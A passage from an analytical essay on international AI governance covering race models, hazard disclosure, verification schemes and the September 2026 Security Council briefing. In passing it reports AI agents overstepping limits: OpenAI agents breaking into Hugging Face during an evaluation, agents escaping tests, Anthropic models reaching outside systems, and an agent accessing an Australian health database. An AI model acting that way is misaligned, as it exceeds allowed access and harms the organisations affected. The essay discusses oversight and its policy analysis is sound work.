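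Information about who is ahead can therefore provoke rivals who have no agreement, but it can also help rivals who want to keep an agreement they have made. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader would want to know whether the laggard was keeping its promise, but a public ranking of everyone's unreleased models would be a poor way to check.

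### Publishing what goes wrong

In the race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, information means news about capability. An informing body could also publish news about hazards, such as how an AI agent escaped from a test or which safeguard failed. This can reduce how much precautions slow a team down. If both teams learned from an accident report how to get the same protection for half the loss of speed, the laggard in the earlier example with public capabilities would have to give up twice as much safety to make up the leader's advantage. The leader's safety would double from 0.25 to 0.5. By contrast, a ranking that revealed a lead of only 0.04 would lower it to 0.05.

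That calculation assumes that developers do not already know the better precaution and that news of a hazard reveals nothing about progress. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes close to meeting both assumptions, since other companies could learn from it how to isolate their agents without learning much about who was ahead. But when Anthropic warned that Mythos could find thousands of software flaws, it also told competitors that it had a model capable of finding them.

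*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. A warning lets defenders prepare but may lead a rival to speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a warning suggests that the sender is advanced. Advanced laboratories also have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

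In one of Ding's invented examples, 28% of less advanced laboratories with proof of a danger publish a warning, compared with 18% of advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the defenders' preparations still reduce the overall risk of an accident slightly. If Ding makes the reward for warning large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings do more harm than good. Adding a confidential channel to the original example cuts the share of warnings that make the rival speed up from 61% to 8%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

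An informing body could provide that channel only if it kept secrets from the rival, which would be difficult for a UN body whose members include both sides' governments. Requiring every laboratory to publish its proof would also create a problem, because the advanced ones could no longer stay silent, and in Ding's example the rival would always speed up.

There is little evidence that real companies behave this way. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted cybersecurity access soon after the Mythos announcement, but we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI has reported starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so news of progress can redirect research.

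These arguments suggest different rules for different kinds of information.

| Information | Likely effect on rivals | Sensible audience |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead, including results for unreleased models | Calms some distant rivals, provokes close ones and helps to police an agreement | The parties to an agreement |
| Causes of accidents, failed safeguards and fixes | Makes precautions cheaper | Everyone, once publication would not help attackers |
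| A newly discovered dangerous capability | Helps defenders but also reveals progress | Defenders first, then the public |

A body could limit what a hazard report reveals about a developer's progress by leaving out the developer's name, combining reports from several companies or waiting until similar models are public. But an anonymous report is harder to check, and a delay leaves some defenders unprepared. Promises to report incidents would also have to specify who receives the details.

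The body should set its rules for publishing rankings before it knows who is ahead. If it published them only when the gap was wide, which is when they are most likely to calm people, rivals would soon work out that no ranking meant a close race. The missing ranking would then provoke them as much as a published one would have.

None of the models shows how much weight such a body should give to countries that are not racing. Everyone in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Fudenberg is a competitor, and Ding's defenders only respond to warnings. A public warning might save a country such as Ghana a great deal of money but also make two American companies hurry. Governments would have to decide whether the savings justified the faster race without knowing the size of either effect.

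## Proposals to add standards and verification

A body that only informs governments can establish how dangerous a model is, but it cannot require anyone to act on that finding. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, called for an institution that might also set standards for frontier AI, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability. Two days later, the heads of three AI companies made some similar requests at the UN Security Council. In November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on testing models and reporting incidents. The US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, wants no new global structure.

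### Why information may not be enough

Suppose a company expects a $1 billion profit from a model that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the profit. A body that only informs governments could estimate and publish this risk, and the company could accept the estimate but still release the model because others would bear the loss. Its home government might allow the release because it would collect the taxes while much of the damage fell abroad. More information would not change either decision, but a rule against the release would, and a court that made the company pay for the damage might.

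Governments also ignore warnings that they would benefit from heeding. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but its advice was not binding, and many governments waited to act. The independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 "a lost month".

A body without compulsory access may not learn of the dangers it should warn about. Voluntary testing mostly covers models that a company is about to release. An institute that examined only finished products would have missed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out during an internal evaluation. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, by Hugging Face's count. The institute would also have missed an earlier incident in May involving OpenAI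 agents, and four cases in which Anthropic has reported that its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

Companies that want to slow down may need verification too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The details matter because a company that slows down falls behind if its rivals only pretend to. An inspector with a right to enter all their data centres could reassure each of them.

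These are strong arguments, but formal powers do not guarantee a response either. The IAEA's board took more than a year to refer Iran to the Security Council, although the agency's Statute required the referral. A body with the power to block AI releases could also block a harmless one by mistake.

A milder option is for governments to promise to answer international AI warnings, as the US transport secretary must answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. The secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for refusing a recommendation. Under a similar duty, governments would keep control of their policies but could no longer ignore a warning without leaving a record. The duty would not help a body that lacked the evidence to issue a warning.

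### Belfield's agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, set out one of the more ambitious plans in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). He proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and monitor whether states follow common safety rules. Governments would regulate AI companies, and the agency would check and certify the governments.

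National regulation would start with companies notifying their government before a very large training run. Over time, companies might need the regulator's approval before starting the run and before releasing the model. Belfield would select runs by the amount of computing they use, because nobody knows what a model can do until after training. He cites a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A modern one-gigawatt data centre performing about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second would pass that in about four days. He expected the threshold to rise, but a regulator that kept raising it might miss smaller runs that better methods had made just as dangerous.

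To catch unreported training runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy training a model. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, so the company's methods stay secret. If a company has declared a group of chips idle but is using 10% of them, 44 random challenges have a 99% chance of reaching at least one of the chips in use. If it is using only 1% of them, the same chance takes 459 challenges. But a chip serving ordinary customers is busy too, so in a working data centre the auditors would also need usage records.

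Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, the penalty for a state without a certified system of regulation would be losing the ability to import the most advanced chips. He thinks this could work because many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use nuclear goods that supplier countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield admits that his plan would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. The plan built on an American executive order that made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, after Belfield wrote. Trump's June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, would therefore have to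 reverse its policy before the agency had much to certify there.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

The September appeal is shorter and vaguer. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the first signatories, including the leaders of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and other leaders could still sign. At that point, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

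The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", though only a government can make a test mandatory, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Only their last request concerns a new institution, which they ask UN members to "explore creating" rather than to create.

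The proposal to convene states at capability thresholds is the most original part. It falls between informing and regulating, because governments would have to meet but would not have to agree. A threshold might be the ability to take over a simulated company network without help, which Mythos showed in April. Someone would have to choose the test, run it on every new frontier model and report the result. If governments then took six weeks to meet, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow by more than a fifth in that time, at the pace the British institute measured in February. If developers could decline the test, a model might cross a threshold without anyone calling a meeting.

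The next text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The French presidency published the same text under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). President Macron gave higher totals of signatories at the Bridgetown summit two weeks later.

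The Paris text's clearest promise is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. A ministry with few experts could then compare models without collecting reports from a dozen websites. But the signatories did not say who decides which findings are sensitive, and the results that mattered most in April would surely have counted as sensitive.

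Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes beyond testing before release, and would cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The promise on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which allows them to continue their current practices.

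The passage on incident alerts is weaker still. The signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning, but in the details they only "recognize the value" of timely reports and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline for reporting an accident and name nobody to receive the report.

| Proposal | What informs | What verifies | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
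| Belfield's plan | Notice of large training runs, usage reports and evaluation results | Checks on chips, inspections of data centres, and an agency that monitors states | National regulation, and no advanced chips for uncertified states |
| Call for Control | Shared incident reports, and access to expertise in every region | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a new institution | Nothing yet, though the signatories want mandatory tests and common standards |
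| Paris Declaration | A public repository of test results, disclosure of known risks, and perhaps shared alerts | Independent evaluation where developers consider it appropriate | Only the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |

### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but its meeting on 23 September was a briefing. France called the meeting and argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

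The choice of speakers had changed since the year before. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that the briefers in September 2025 were Secretary-General Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer science professor. This time Bengio was the only one of the four speakers who did not run a company. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gives the planned order: Bengio, then Altman, then Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video.

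Reuters reported that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to brief the Council (cited in Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). But Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting names only the other four as invited speakers, and the main accounts do not mention any requests from the two companies. The Council therefore heard from developers in only one of the two countries whose race it discussed.

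Bengio was the harshest, telling ambassadors that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". He rejected their claim that competition forces them to hurry: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to Stanciuc, he also called for mandatory licences for frontier developers. He may well be right about licensing, but the UN Panel he co-chairs is not allowed to prescribe policy, and ambassadors could easily have mistaken his personal view for one of its findings.

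Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company heads asked for different things. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about threats. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted global testing standards, and evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments. Delangue wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents do, and called for wider use of open-source AI.

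Each request suits the speaker's business to some extent. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it gains if more people use them. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models extensively and could meet a common standard more easily than a small competitor could. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Altman conceded that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

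Ambassadors had some protection against a one-sided account. The Council heard from OpenAI and from Delangue, who ran the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, and the UN Panel had published its brief on the incident two days earlier. But the brief relied on published evidence, and no ambassador could send someone to look at the agents' records. The companies described the danger and proposed the remedy, and a government with no testers couldn't judge either one.

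On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A system for sharing incident reports would have let other countries check their own databases for similar access, and all four speakers wanted some version of one. Seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed the Paris Declaration, which used its softest wording for incident reporting.

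### Washington, Beijing and London

American officials have consistently opposed global governance of AI. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework. At the Security Council, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

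There is a serious case against an international regulator. American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international agency. If one country makes a bad rule, others can see the results and avoid it, whereas a bad global rule would affect every country. An agency that inspected frontier developers would also impose most of its costs on the United States, and its inspectors might pass secrets to China. The weakness of the argument is that people in other countries also bear the risks of American models but cannot vote in American elections.

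Governments that reject an institution can still exchange information. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents as one of the week's main developments. Two rivals may be more willing to tell each other about an accident than to let a third party investigate it. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between them, but Kenya or Brazil would learn nothing unless one of the rivals chose to pass the information on.

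In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and says that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This sounds close to the Call for Control, but China was not among its first signatories. Supporting the UN in general also carries little risk for China, since it has a veto in the Security Council. Letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be a better test of its position, but neither the spokesperson nor China's ambassador at the Council meeting is reported to have offered that.

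In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang warned at the time that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal focused more on sharing technology and coordinating rules than on checking what developers do. The organization could help states with few experts, especially if it gave them computing power and training. It would do less for verification, because the United States is unlikely to trust a Shanghai-based body's findings about Chinese models, just as China would doubt an American-led body.

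Russia's representative told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus between governments. Consensus would give every government a veto, as it does in the climate panel.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The group includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so it could bring together the most important governments without involving all 193 UN members. G20 leaders also set a useful precedent in 2009 by creating the Financial Stability Board, which arranged the Mythos briefings despite having no binding powers. But the G20 also works by consensus, and most countries with few AI experts do not belong to it.

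### Who verification would favour

Some governments fear that a verification system would make the present leaders' advantage permanent. Under Belfield's plan, for example, a country that wanted to train its first frontier model in 2030 would need a certificate from the agency and chips from suppliers that are mostly American or allied with the United States. The standards would come largely from people who had already built such models. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. China would have good reason to think that accepting this plan would mean staying behind.

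Fixed costs could have a similar effect on companies. If each inspection cost a developer $20 million, that would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion training programme but 20% to one of $100 million. Belfield answers that a computing threshold would exempt small developers, and that compliance costs are small for any developer able to exceed it. This is reasonable as long as the threshold rises with the amount of computing the leading developers use. If it stayed at 10²⁶ operations while computing became cheaper, it would cover more and more developers that were far behind the leaders.

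Even without verification, other countries would struggle to catch up, because the leaders already have most of the chips. Delangue warned the Council of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and the rest. A country such as Barbados, which has no plans to train a frontier model, would lose little under a verification system and could learn much from it. India or Brazil would have more to lose, but might accept it if inspections began with the largest developers, any state that passed had a guaranteed right to buy chips, and countries without frontier developers could vote on the standards.

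### Whether an informing body can grow

Belfield imagines his agency growing in five phases: running the first frontier evaluations, developing the network of testing institutes, agreeing on rules at AI summits, monitoring compliance, and trying out inspections. The institutes have started on the first two. Monitoring is a much bigger step, because governments can leave a test exercise whenever they like, but under monitoring they have to let outsiders report that they broke the rules. The IAEA took that step with the help of a new treaty, and got its stronger inspection rules only after it missed Iraq's secret programme.

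Aviation introduced verification more gradually. In 1996 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, began assessing how well governments supervised their airlines, but only at a government's request. In 1999 it made the audits compulsory for all its members, and governments later agreed to make the results public. The agency still cannot ground an aircraft. But the United States and the European Union can restrict or ban foreign airlines they consider badly supervised, so governments have a strong reason to supervise their airlines well.

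The auditors examine a government's inspectors, laws and records, so aircraft makers don't have to reveal their designs to them. An AI agency could begin similarly, by checking whether each government actually tests the models its country's companies build. This would require less access than testing the models itself, and would fit Belfield's idea of certifying states. The pressure to comply would have to come from a large market. The European Union has some leverage because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models on the European market and fine developers that refuse. It has less leverage over a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale.

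Companies might tell a body less once it could use the information against them. Suppose developers have 100 serious incidents in a year and voluntarily report 60 of them to an informing body. If the body gains powers to verify reports and refer cases for punishment, they might report only 20. Its inspectors would then have to find 40 of the 80 hidden incidents, or half, for the body to know about as many as before. If they found 30%, it would know about roughly 44. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. The 44 incidents might also be more useful to know about than the original 60, since companies would presumably hide the most embarrassing incidents first and inspectors might find some of those.

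The body could avoid some of this loss by punishing concealment more than accidents, as the American aviation regulator does with pilots. It could also keep its incident reports in a separate office that its inspectors could not search. Companies would trust this only if member governments respected it too, and governments would find that hard when a report might describe a threat to their own banks.

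Inspectors can also learn from employees what companies would not volunteer. In a declaration made in Paris, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer in London or Paris would be covered, but the United States was not among the original signatories, so an engineer in San Francisco had no such promise from the government best able to protect her.
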